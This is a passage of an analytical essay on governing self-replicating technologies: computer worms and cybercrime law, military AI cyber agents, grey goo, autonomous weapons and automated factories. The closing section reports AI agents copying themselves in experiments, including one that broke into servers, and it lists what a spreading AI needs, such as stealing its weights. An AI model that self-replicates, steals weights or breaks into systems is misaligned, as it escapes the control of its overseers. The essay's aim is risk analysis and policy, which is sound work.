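A newer treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, is open to every country but is not yet in force. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, following a Russian initiative. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reported in early December 2026 that 96 countries had signed the treaty, but that it had only three of the 40 ratifications needed for it to take effect. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three countries that ratified it as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. The United States has not signed.

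Governments are already discussing additions to the UN Cybercrime Convention. In *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, Anjum and Abdalla (2026) describe a Chinese proposal to criminalise the deliberate spreading of false information with AI, and a broader Russian draft that covers extremism and the criminal use of AI. They object that the convention is technologically neutral and can already apply to crimes that people commit with AI. Britain, Norway, New Zealand and the European Union have also urged restraint. The objection seems right for worms, because releasing one is the same offence whether a person or an AI model wrote the code. The proposals would mostly make the treaty cover more speech.

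Prosecution comes after a worm's release, and only if investigators can find someone to charge. No one has stood trial for Slammer. The threat of punishment may deter some people, but nobody can count the worms they would have written. Bartoli, in *Cybersecurity and the Fight against Cybercrime*, finds that criminal law proved insufficient and that the European Union has moved towards preventive regulation. One EU directive, for example, obliges operators of essential services to manage their security risks and to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident. The security duties could reduce the number of vulnerable computers. The warning would come far too late for a worm like Slammer, though it might help against a slower one.

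### Norms, attribution and sanctions

Treaties on crime do little about states that release worms themselves. The law of armed conflict forbids indiscriminate weapons, but most attacks on computers happen outside open war. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for peacetime. Under these norms, states should not intentionally damage one another's critical infrastructure, knowingly let others use their territory for attacks, or interfere with one another's emergency response teams. The General Assembly called on all states to follow the norms.

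Less than two years later, a successor group of experts failed to agree on a report. Within days, Russia released NotPetya, which hit Ukrainian banks, hospitals and power companies. The norms have no inspectors or penalties, but they do give other governments an agreed standard to cite when accusing someone.

Such accusations take time. The United States and Britain publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack. The United States imposed sanctions that March, and the European Union followed in 2020. In October 2020 an American grand jury indicted six Russian military intelligence officers, none of whom has stood trial. No government imposed comparable penalties for Stuxnet.

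Sanctions might still affect a government's later decisions about such attacks. Microsoft observed in 2022 that Russia was confining its data-destroying programs to particular networks inside Ukraine, which it had not done in 2017. Russia may have feared further penalties, but it may equally have wanted to avoid drawing NATO countries into the war or to spare its own companies.

### Emergency response

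Within weeks of the Morris worm, the American defence research agency DARPA responded by funding the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University. Hundreds of governments, companies and universities now have such teams. They collect reports of attacks, analyse malicious programs and tell network operators how to block them and repair the damage.

Emergency response is the only one of these tools that has stopped a worm while it was spreading. In 1988, before any official response team existed, programmers at Berkeley and MIT analyzed the Morris worm and circulated fixes within about a day. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm infected about 200,000 computers before Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed an unregistered web address in its code and registered it. This largely stopped the spread because WannaCry checked that address and shut down if it got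 an answer, which Hutchins had not known when he registered it.

Responders have also had partial successes. From late 2008 the Conficker worm infected millions of computers, and a coalition of companies and researchers blocked the web addresses through which its makers could have sent it commands. This denied the makers control of most copies, but many computers stayed infected for years. NotPetya did most of its damage within hours, so responders could do little except disconnect machines and later rebuild networks.

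### Military AI cyber agents

All these worms followed fixed instructions. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that states may build worms that can plan. It defines a military AI cyber agent as a fully autonomous AI agent that plans and carries out attacks on computer networks. Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed one.

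They first considered feasibility, dividing a cyberattack into seven stages, from studying the target to carrying out the mission. They found AI tools that could already handle each of the first six more or less alone. The tools were weakest at the seventh, in which the attacker has to decide what to do inside an unfamiliar network. They expected this gap to close as agents learned to complete longer tasks. Agents have since improved a great deal at such tasks, so the gap is a weaker reason for doubt than it was in 2025.

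Dubber and Lazar also see two motives for states to field autonomous agents. Threatening a rival's electricity, fuel or water gives a government leverage. An agent could also serve as a "dead hand" that retaliates even if an enemy has destroyed the government or cut it off from the internet, which might appeal to countries that can't afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar fear that competition would lead states to field such agents before testing them properly.

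Losing control of such an agent would be so dangerous because it could replicate. An autonomous tank that goes wrong soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, but a program needs neither. Dubber and Lazar imagine an agent that spreads copies of itself, or parts of itself, over many networks and replaces those that defenders remove. Experiments can test whether AI models are able to copy themselves to new computers, but a state could also build in that ability deliberately. To stop the spread, defenders would only have to keep the reproduction number below one, so Dubber and Lazar overstate the task when they say that defenders would have to find every fragment. But an agent that could find new flaws might push the number back up after each repair.

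Dubber and Lazar recommend three kinds of countermeasure:

- Preventing proliferation: states should guard these tools against leaks and keep them away from proxy groups, and researchers should weigh the risks before publishing models that can attack networks autonomously.
- Defensive AI: operators should have systems that recognise unusual behaviour instead of known programs, and researchers should develop ways to trap or disable an agent.
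- Resilience: operators of power and water systems should divide their networks into separate parts and keep manual controls and offline backups.

The case for resilience is the strongest, because resilience would be useful even if the agents never existed. After NotPetya, Maersk had to rebuild its network from the only surviving copy of a crucial directory. That copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it before the worm arrived. Keeping an offline backup would have made the recovery less dependent on luck.

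The argument has several weak points. An AI model is far larger than a worm. Slammer was 376 bytes long, whereas a 100-gigabyte model takes at least 13 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and relatively few computers could run it. It would therefore spread more slowly than Slammer and to fewer computers. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without being detected in time, and that an agent could choose its hosts selectively. They concede that running one model in pieces across distant computers would be slow and unreliable, but consider this an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve within a few years. Even if they are right, an agent that hides by copying itself slowly and selectively gives defenders more time.

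The dead hand works as a deterrent only if the enemy knows about it, but a government that demonstrates which flaws its agent exploits allows the enemy to repair them. States also have reasons to avoid weapons they can't control, as most biological weapons programmes did, though NotPetya is the best evidence that such reasons are not always enough. Dubber and Lazar do not estimate how many people an agent would kill. They put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami near the bottom of the scale of catastrophes, and NotPetya, despite its cost, was far less severe.

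They doubt that a ban would work because attack tools are cheap and easy to deny, states can't let inspectors see them without making them useless, and code leaks more easily than nuclear material. They add that a ban might make defenders complacent. The first three points are good reasons not to rely on a treaty, but complacency is a weaker objection, since governments can prohibit something while preparing for violations. States could also adopt a narrower ban by promising not to release cyber weapons that spread without limit. This would allow other forms of hacking and would not require anyone to disclose the software flaws they know about. Other governments could not check the promise in advance, but after a release, researchers could examine copies of the weapon for limits like those they found in Stuxnet.

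## Self-replicating nanomachines

A self-replicating nanomachine would be smaller than most bacteria and would assemble copies of itself from the molecules around it. Nobody has built one, but people argued about them for two decades and drafted rules for them. The debate goes back to the mathematical question of whether any machine could reproduce.

### Von Neumann's scheme

In the 1940s John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. If the machine works from a description, it must also give the new machine a copy of that description. But a description that included a complete copy of itself would have to include a copy of that copy, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this by using one description in two ways. His machine has a constructor, which builds whatever a description specifies, and a copier, which duplicates any description without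 interpreting it. The constructor follows the machine's own description to build a new constructor and copier. The copier then duplicates that description for the new machine, which can repeat the process.

Living cells do much the same. A cell reads its DNA to make proteins, and copies the DNA when it divides. The scheme also shows how machines could evolve. A machine built with a bent arm can still have normal offspring, because the constructor works from the description, but every later copy inherits an error in the description itself.

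Von Neumann designed his self-replicating machine for an imaginary grid of squares, each of which changes according to the state of its neighbours. Programmers published the first complete version in 1995, and it needed about 63 billion steps to copy itself. Self-replicating machines are therefore logically possible, but this doesn't establish whether anyone could build one out of atoms.

### Grey goo and relinquishment

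In his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", machines that would build things by putting molecules in chosen positions. A single assembler would be too slow to be useful, because even at a billion atoms a second it would need 19 million years to put together 12 grams of carbon. The assemblers would therefore build more assemblers first. If each took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one would become about 69 billion in ten hours.

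Drexler warned that tough, self-replicating artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People called this scenario grey goo.

Concern about self-replicating nanomachines reached a much wider public through Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) pointed out that a bomb explodes only once, but robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines could all multiply. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, so individuals or small groups could use them to cause mass destruction. He considered runaway copying on computer networks a nuisance by comparison, which seems too mild after the NotPetya malware attack.

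Joy called on scientists to give up whole lines of research, and cited America's renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent. He also thought it was already late to act. Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology* quotes his complaint that the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss arms control, had started roughly 15 years too late. Hughes (2007) writes in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that Joy's essay introduced many watchdog groups to these dangers, and that one of them, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

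The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, disagreed. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he argued that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and oversight were the better response. Freitas and Merkle went further in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), claiming that relinquishment would make the world more dangerous because it would fail to stop the research and would mainly slow the responsible groups who might develop defences. This is a fair objection to giving up a whole field, but America had renounced only biological weapons and continued its biological research.

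### Freitas's limits

Robert Freitas, then at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first systematic attempt to calculate how fast replicators could consume the living world. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) assumes that the smallest workable replicator would have about 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. Life on Earth contains enough carbon for roughly a trillion tonnes of such machines. A single replicator would reach that mass after about 109 doublings, or about three hours. Freitas calculated just over two hours because he assumed that each new part could start work before the whole machine was complete.

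Replicators drifting on the wind from one place would need about a month to reach the whole world, but only about 40 minutes if someone scattered them evenly over a million sites. Distance therefore protects much better against a laboratory accident than against an attack.

Materials might also run short. The designs of the time contained far more sulphur than living things do, and gathering enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower, though a better design might need less. Living matter would supply both carbon and energy, but perhaps not enough energy to turn all the carbon into diamond-like machines. Ordinary rock has too little usable energy, so the replicators would not consume the planet itself.

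Waste heat is the tightest limit. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules, as much as burning a little over two kilograms of petrol. The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and radiates more as it warms. For any given temperature, the last doubling must therefore take at least

t = E / (AεσT⁴ − S)

Here E is the waste heat from the last doubling, A is the Earth's surface area, ε measures how well the surface radiates, σ is a physical constant, T is the surface temperature and S is the heat arriving from the sun. The expression in brackets is the extra heat the Earth can get rid of each second. Freitas's results depend heavily on how much energy the replicators waste:

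| Warming of the Earth's surface | Last doubling at 100 MJ per kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|
| About 4°C | 20 months | 14 hours |
| About 19°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| About 92°C, when water boils | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Faster replicators would heat the planet more, so satellites would detect them sooner. If replicators copied themselves every 100 seconds until they had warmed the Earth by 19 degrees, heat would begin to slow them when they made up only a thousandth of one per cent of living matter. The remaining 17 or so doublings would take seven months. Replicators slow enough to avoid detection by their heat would need many years to multiply as much, and people could find them by sampling soil, water and air.

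Freitas's best-known figure is 20 months for replicators that warm the Earth by about four degrees. This covers only the last doubling, and he calculates that the whole period in which heat limits growth lasts about twice as long. The estimate holds only for machines that waste energy. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it. Freitas's limit is therefore based on foreseeable engineering, and physics might allow much faster replication.

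Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would detect every scenario early, but one of them leaves very little time. Airborne replicators that lived on sunlight and carbon dioxide could multiply until they blotted out the sun. Instruments available in 2000 would probably have detected them at about one per cent of full darkness, which would have followed three and a half hours later. Freitas suggested launching non-replicating machines from a million sites to clear the air with fine nets. Defenders would have to build these machines beforehand, with technology as advanced as the attacker's.

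An attacker could also have the replicators multiply quietly, then stop copying themselves and begin to destroy. Freitas advised defenders to strike while the replicators are still multiplying. After that, pushing the reproduction number below one would achieve nothing, because the damage would no longer depend on new copies.

He recommended satellite monitoring, research on defences and an immediate international moratorium on building non-biological replicators that could forage for themselves. The moratorium would still have allowed simulations, and it was much narrower than Joy's proposal.

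In the mailing-list post *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate full of generalities, but raised several concerns. A reply on the same list argued that the first military uses of nanotechnology would be better jet fighters and mass-produced nuclear weapons. Even a perfect defence against grey goo would not make the technology safe.

### The dispute over feasibility

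All these calculations assumed that someone could build an assembler. Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that this was impossible. He said that an assembler would have to control the neighbouring atoms to place a single atom, and that there was no room for enough "fingers" to do so. He also said that some atoms would stick to the fingers.

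Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right positions, much as enzymes do, or ribosomes when they build proteins. In an exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes need water and can't make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler said his machines would need neither water nor enzymes. Smalley also accused him of frightening children.

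Neither man had experimental evidence that could settle the matter. Ribosomes are good evidence that molecular machines can build complicated things, but only from a limited range of materials. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or energy efficiency of Drexler's proposed systems. Freitas had needed to assume values for speed and efficiency to get any result.

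Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the whole field of nanotechnology for the government in July 2004. They saw no evidence that anyone would be able to build self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future. They wanted regulators to concentrate on nanoparticles, which were already in products such as sunscreen and whose effects on health were poorly understood.

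### Factories without replicators

By then Drexler himself had stopped recommending replicators. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) said the paper's message was that systems without self-replication would be a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things. He complained that fear of grey goo had hampered public debate and drawn attention away from more serious issues.

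Phoenix and Drexler proposed factories full of tiny fixed machines, each doing one job, as on an assembly line. The machines would join small parts into larger ones until the product was big enough to use. A factory could make the parts for a second factory, so production could grow exponentially, but only while people supplied materials, power and instructions. A machine taken out of the factory would do nothing. A free-living replicator would have to find and digest its own food and carry its own blueprint, abilities that a manufacturer has no use for.

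Freitas had already thought it highly unlikely that free-living replicators would arise by accident. If factories did not need them, the remaining danger was that someone would deliberately build them as weapons. Phoenix and Drexler were more worried that cheap factories would make huge numbers of ordinary weapons and start an arms race.

### The Foresight guidelines

Drexler and 11 others had met in Monterey, California, in February 1999 to draft safety rules. One of the sponsors was the Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that Drexler had co-founded. The group took as its model the American guidelines on recombinant DNA, which privately funded laboratories followed even though they didn't have to. The version that the Foresight Institute published after further discussions in 2000 contains these main rules:

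- No replication in nature: a replicator must not be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Most of the other rules are ways to achieve this.
- An artificial fuel or part: a device should depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature. If it escaped, it could make no more copies once its supply ran out.
- Instructions from outside: a device may depend on broadcast signals to copy itself. In von Neumann's terms, it would have a constructor but no description.
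- No evolution: if a device does carry its own description, encryption should turn any copying error into nonsense. Ordinarily a small error might produce a slightly different machine that spreads better.
- Limits on spread: devices should have built-in expiry dates and leave records of their copying, and developers should share the technology only with people who accept the guidelines.

The rule against evolution makes the artificial fuel a more reliable safeguard. A mirror bacterium made to depend on such a fuel might evolve to live without it, but a replicator with an encrypted description could not, as long as the encryption worked.

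Freitas and Merkle describe a design in which tiny robotic arms on two surfaces build more arms, so that one becomes two, then four, then eight. The arms need an outside supply of ready-made parts, power and computer signals, and the growth stops when they have covered both surfaces.

In 2004 the Foresight Institute made the guidelines stricter. It recommended that manufacturing systems contain no self-replicating machines and that developers use such machines elsewhere only with approval and under control. The new version was a set of scorecards on which developers, companies and governments rated their own compliance from 0 to 5.

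### A hostile builder

Someone who wanted to build a weapon would leave out the safeguards. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get round most guidelines and built-in controls. The rules on access might do a little more, because a group that had to start from a commercial factory would need to break its encryption and avoid leaving records. This could delay terrorists, but not a state with its own factories.

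Controlling materials would not help much either. Jacobstein contrasts the scarce materials in nuclear weapons with carbon, which anyone can get. Making nanomachines depend on an artificial vitamin would limit only designers who chose to build in that need, whereas developers of advanced AI can't easily do without specialised chips.

The group did not endorse a treaty. It argued that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it, and Jacobstein cites the massive violations of the Biological Weapons Convention. This is a strong argument against banning molecular factories, since law-abiding countries would lose both the benefits and the means of defence. It is much weaker against a ban on free-living replicators, which have few legitimate uses. Existing law may also have a gap, because the convention covers biological agents and toxins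 but not machines made of diamond. A treaty with a similar purpose test could close the gap, though it would be just as hard to verify.

Jacobstein's other answer is an "immune system" of defensive machines that would find and disable hostile replicators. He admits that attackers might turn it against itself, as in an autoimmune disease. Joy had objected in late 2000 that such a shield would be too dangerous to deploy. Freitas prefers defenders that can't replicate, which partly answers this objection, but someone would still have to run permanent surveillance of the whole planet.

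### Wasted rules or a cheap precaution

In 2006 Jacobstein wrote that molecular factories might take more than a decade to develop, and twenty years later they still do not exist. The closest thing to a self-copying machine uses living material. In 2021 American researchers reported that clusters of frog cells could push loose cells into piles, which then grew into similar clusters. This worked for a few generations at most, and only in a dish where the researchers supplied the loose cells.

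The guidelines can therefore look like wasted effort. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* reports that a broad consensus seemed to be forming only on the safety of nanoparticles. Open Philanthropy (2015) noted that the word "nanotechnology" now often refers to largely unrelated work on materials and small devices. Jacobstein says that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation made it hard to get the guidelines accepted.

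But the guidelines required little effort or sacrifice. Twelve people wrote the first draft in a weekend, a few of them revised it over the next seven years, and no laboratory had to stop useful work. Anyone who does build molecular factories will now know which ability to leave out and how to make a replicator depend on something people control. The guidelines are not the only reason to avoid replicators, since Phoenix and Drexler rejected replicators largely because factories would be more efficient. Nobody knows whether developers would have followed the guidelines if free-living replicators had been more efficient.

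Joy's proposal would have been a much more harmful mistake. He wanted to restrict several fields, including genetic engineering, so patients would have lost treatments for the sake of preventing nanomachines that were never built. Early rules are easier to defend when they forbid one dangerous ability and leave the rest of the field alone, as the proposed ban on mirror bacteria would.

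## Autonomous weapons and the factories that could build them

An autonomous weapon chooses its own targets but does not copy itself, so its reproduction number is zero. An industry could copy itself, though, if automated factories made weapons, robots and more automated factories. This self-replicating system would be as large as a national economy.

The number of people available to make and operate weapons currently limits the size of every arsenal. Autonomous weapons don't need operators, and fully automated factories could build them without workers.

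### Weapons without operators

Navies have used guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles since about 1980, long before modern AI. AI allows a weapon to recognise more varied targets, such as vehicles and people. Activists say that armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few conflicts (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). The UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any such use by August 2026 (Keaten, 2026, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). Outsiders often can't verify these claims, because a wrecked drone seldom shows whether a person approved its last attack.

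Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, worries most about how many autonomous weapons an attacker could use at once. An attacker with a hundred pilots can fly about a hundred piloted drones at once, but could launch as many autonomous drones as it could obtain. Russell argues in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* that even a small terrorist group could therefore deploy a very large number. He sees no obvious way to stop people from making a few autonomous weapons at home, but thinks a few would be not much worse than a few piloted drones. Swarms could cause tens of thousands of casualties, and eventually millions.

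When Russell wrote, a fully autonomous drone had to be about half a metre across to carry its processor and battery. He expected special low-power chips to shrink it to a few centimetres, so that a million would fit in a shipping container. That number is about right if the attacker packs them tightly. Drones that small would not fly far, so the container would have to be close to its target. Someone would also have to manufacture a million drones, which is beyond any terrorist group today.

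### A factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980 a NASA study group in Santa Clara, California, designed a factory that would make copies of itself on the Moon. Robert Freitas, who later calculated how fast grey goo could spread, edited the group's report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, with William Gilbreath (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). Von Neumann had shown that self-replication was logically possible, and the group wanted to know whether engineers could achieve it with real materials.

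NASA would land a "seed" of 100 tons, which would unpack itself over the first year. Robots would then dig up lunar soil, extract metals and other elements, make parts from them and assemble the parts into more machines. The group assumed the seed could produce 100 tons of its own components in a working year, enough for one copy. In the report's table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because solar panels produce nothing during the two-week lunar night.

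By the tenth working year, simple doubling would give 512 factories with a total output of about 51,000 tons a year. The report also gives a figure of about 1.2 million tons a year for factories that cooperate, with each new one joining the work as soon as it is finished. Their number would multiply by about 2.7 each year instead of doubling. The formula behind the higher figure seems to give each year's output about a year too early, since a single factory would still need a whole year to build the second.

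The group's main engineering problem was "closure", the ability of a factory to make all its own parts. A machine that makes ball bearings has parts of its own, which the factory must also be able to make. If each part on the list of things to make adds on average less than one new part, the list eventually ends. Otherwise it grows for ever and the factory can never copy itself completely.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that a factory could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure. People on Earth would send the rest as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics and precision instruments. Making the last few per cent on site would mean processing much more soil. To reach 90 per cent closure in the factory's materials, robots would have to process between 2 and 14 tons of soil per ton of factory. Full closure would take 45 tons with the group's own simple design, and nearly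 3,000 if the factory used every element that American industry used.

Whoever supplies the vitamin parts can stop the copying by withholding them, and the artificial fuel in the Foresight guidelines was meant to allow similar control. The group also considered selling "mule" factories that lacked some software or process needed for replication. It expected a black market in "bootstrap kits" that would restore the missing ability, and doubted that any government or company could hold back the technology for long. It warned that a freely replicating system on Earth might compete with people for space and energy, or smother them in its waste.

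### The industrial explosion

Forethought, a research organisation, applied a similar idea to the economy in a 2025 essay on what it called the industrial explosion. It estimated that AI directing human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories using existing physical technology could then copy themselves about once a year. The essay suggested that nanotechnology might eventually cut the copying time to days or weeks, but that estimate relies on machines like those Drexler imagined.

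Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar figure from economic data. He used American government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumed that robots and computer chips could replace every worker, and calculated how fast the economy could then grow if it reinvested everything it could. Output would double in about a year, compared with a few decades now. Construction delays would lengthen this to somewhat under two years, and an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

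An automated economy could grow much faster because it could manufacture its own workers. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and there would be little point in building many more factories without people to staff them. Even so, Binder expects growth to start slowly, with total production taking several years to double, because few autonomous robots exist and the machine tools for making more are scarce.

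He also argues that a country with an automated industry could make shells and drones without defence workers, so a small population would no longer prevent it from having a large arsenal. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would have four times its rival's production.

Several requirements for a self-copying industry are still unmet. The argument requires AI that can do any mental work people can do, at a competitive cost, and Binder does not think current systems are close to this. Robots can fold laundry and assemble boxes, but a self-copying industry would need them to install furnaces and repair one another. The Japanese company FANUC has used robots to help build robots since the early 1980s, but people still design and maintain its factories, and other companies supply many of the parts. The most advanced computer chips depend on machines from one Dutch company,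 ASML. Any automated industry that might exist soon would have to get these chips from outside, as "vitamin parts" it cannot make itself.

In response to worries about such bottlenecks, Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This would work for tasks people can learn quickly, but few people know how to build a chip-making machine. His tables also average over whole industries, which can hide a shortage of one crucial item. The one-year doubling time is probably too short for the early stages, but even doubling every five years would be faster than China's economy at its fastest, when it took about seven years to double.

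Growth at this speed is much slower than the Slammer worm's, and governments could see the factories and cut off their electricity. But a government that owned the factories would have no reason to stop its own arms industry. Diplomats in Geneva have already discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and an industry that doubled every year would grow more than a thousandfold in that time.

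### The Geneva talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties, which decide by consensus. The parties banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had deployed them widely. The convention can therefore ban a weapon before it is in wide use, at least when armed forces are willing to do without it.

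The Seventh Review Conference met from 16 to 21 November 2026. Government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be legally binding. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

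The conference ended in a compromise after 4 a.m. on the Saturday. The experts will develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, according to the news site Anews. They could produce a binding protocol, a voluntary code or nothing.

In October, 163 states in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The vote shows that most governments want talks but doesn't oblige any of them to accept binding rules.

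The opponents argue that the law of armed conflict already applies to autonomous weapons and is sufficient. The United States and Israel have said in earlier rounds that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and spare civilians, for example when a munition destroys itself after failing to find its target. On this view, a ban would block weapons that could save lives. Russia has argued that states have no agreed definition of the weapons, and that restrictions could obstruct civilian work on robotics and AI.

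The Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine, citing *The Guardian*, reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. It adds that diplomats accused the Russian delegation of deliberately dragging out the talks. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, so it never reviewed how well states were complying with the existing protocols.

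The argument about accuracy is reasonable for weapons that attack missiles or tanks. It is weaker for weapons that attack people, because the machine would have to recognise when someone is wounded or surrendering. A government that expects its weapons to be accurate could accept a rule against inaccurate ones.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. Frederico Meyer of Brazil, who also chairs the talks on biological weapons, said "Diplomats are very slow." Anews reported that the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads the campaign group Stop Killer Robots,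 said the delay put civilians at risk.

Some campaigners would rather negotiate outside the convention, where no opponent could veto a treaty. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months, about as long as the 2008 ban on cluster munitions took. States negotiated that ban outside the convention, and the General Assembly could start talks on autonomous weapons by majority vote. But the United States and Russia never joined that ban or the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, and in 2025 five European countries that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban. A new treaty might do little to restrain the countries that make most autonomous weapons, though it could discourage their allies from buying them.

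### What existing law forbids

Most of the relevant law is in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks, including those using weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military target or whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires. The article also bans attacks likely to cause civilian harm excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

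A machine that copied itself freely across a battlefield would almost certainly be illegal, because its user could not limit its effects. The same reasoning applies to state-built computer worms that spread without limit, if a state uses them in war. The legality of ordinary autonomous weapons depends on the circumstances. A commander might lawfully use a tank-recognising drone in an empty desert, but not in a town where it might mistake a bus for a tank.

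Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Few other rules of war apply so early, but each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. Only a minority of states are known to have a regular procedure for these reviews. A software update can change what an autonomous weapon attacks, so a state would have to repeat the review throughout the weapon's life.

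Russia is a party to the protocol, but the United States and Israel are not. The United States still accepts the ban on indiscriminate attacks and reviews its weapons under its own policy.

None of these rules limits production. A robot factory is not a weapon, so Article 36 does not require states to review it. If a state may lawfully use one drone, it may build a million of them. The number could matter when a commander launches them together, since nobody could supervise a million attacks and the combined harm to civilians might be excessive. But this restricts only how a state uses its arsenal. The instrument under discussion in Geneva will probably not limit production either, because the experts' mandate is mainly about applying the law of armed conflict.

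### Limits on numbers

Older arms control treaties did limit numbers. In 1922 the leading naval powers agreed to cap the total tonnage of their battleships, and scrapped dozens of ships. Competition moved to cruisers, and Japan left the agreement in 1936. A 1990 treaty allowed NATO and the Soviet bloc 20,000 tanks each in Europe, with similar limits on artillery and aircraft. Governments destroyed more than 50,000 pieces of equipment under it, and inspectors visited bases to count what remained. Russia withdrew in 2023.

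Inspectors could count battleships and tanks because these were large and slow to build. They could not use satellites to find a million small drones in a shipping container. They also could not easily tell autonomous drones from piloted ones, since the difference may be only software. Russell suggests building piloted drones with no connection between the onboard processor and the firing circuit. Inspectors could check for this, but an owner could add the connection after the inspection.

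A limit on all armed drones would avoid this difficulty, but a government could break it quickly. Ukraine reported making more than two million drones in 2024, mostly small piloted ones. At that rate, a country could exceed a limit of 100,000 within three weeks, and automated factories could do it faster. Limits on numbers would therefore have to cover production as well as stockpiles.

Some treaties already provide for factory inspections. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare civilian plants that make certain chemicals above set quantities, and to admit inspectors. Russell cites the chemical rules as a model for keeping drones from terrorists. He proposes that manufacturers check their customers and build in remote off switches, and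 that governments watch for people stockpiling components or setting up assembly lines.

Such measures could work against groups that have to buy their drones or parts. States would be harder to restrain, because automated factories could make tractors one month and weapons the next. Few governments would accept a limit on their whole industry, especially if they expected a rival to cheat and outgrow them. A narrower agreement could require states to declare plants that make armed drones, and require human approval before automated factories build more factories. Inspectors would find a factory more easily than a drone, because a factory needs land, materials and a great deal of electricity. Chip suppliers could help enforce the agreement by refusing to supply undeclared factories, as long as those factories couldn't make their own chips.

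## AI systems that copy themselves

An AI system consists of computer files, so copying it requires only another suitable computer, not a factory. Since early 2025 researchers have repeatedly got AI agents to copy themselves in experiments. In 2026 an agent broke into a server and installed a copy of itself, which did the same to the next server. Nobody has yet shown that such copies could keep spreading on the open internet.

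### What a copy needs

An AI system that spreads by itself needs five things:

- Its own weights: anyone can download those of an open-weight model, but a closed model would have to steal its weights from the company that runs it.
- A machine with suitable chips: most computers on the internet lack the specialised chips and memory to run a capable model at a useful speed.
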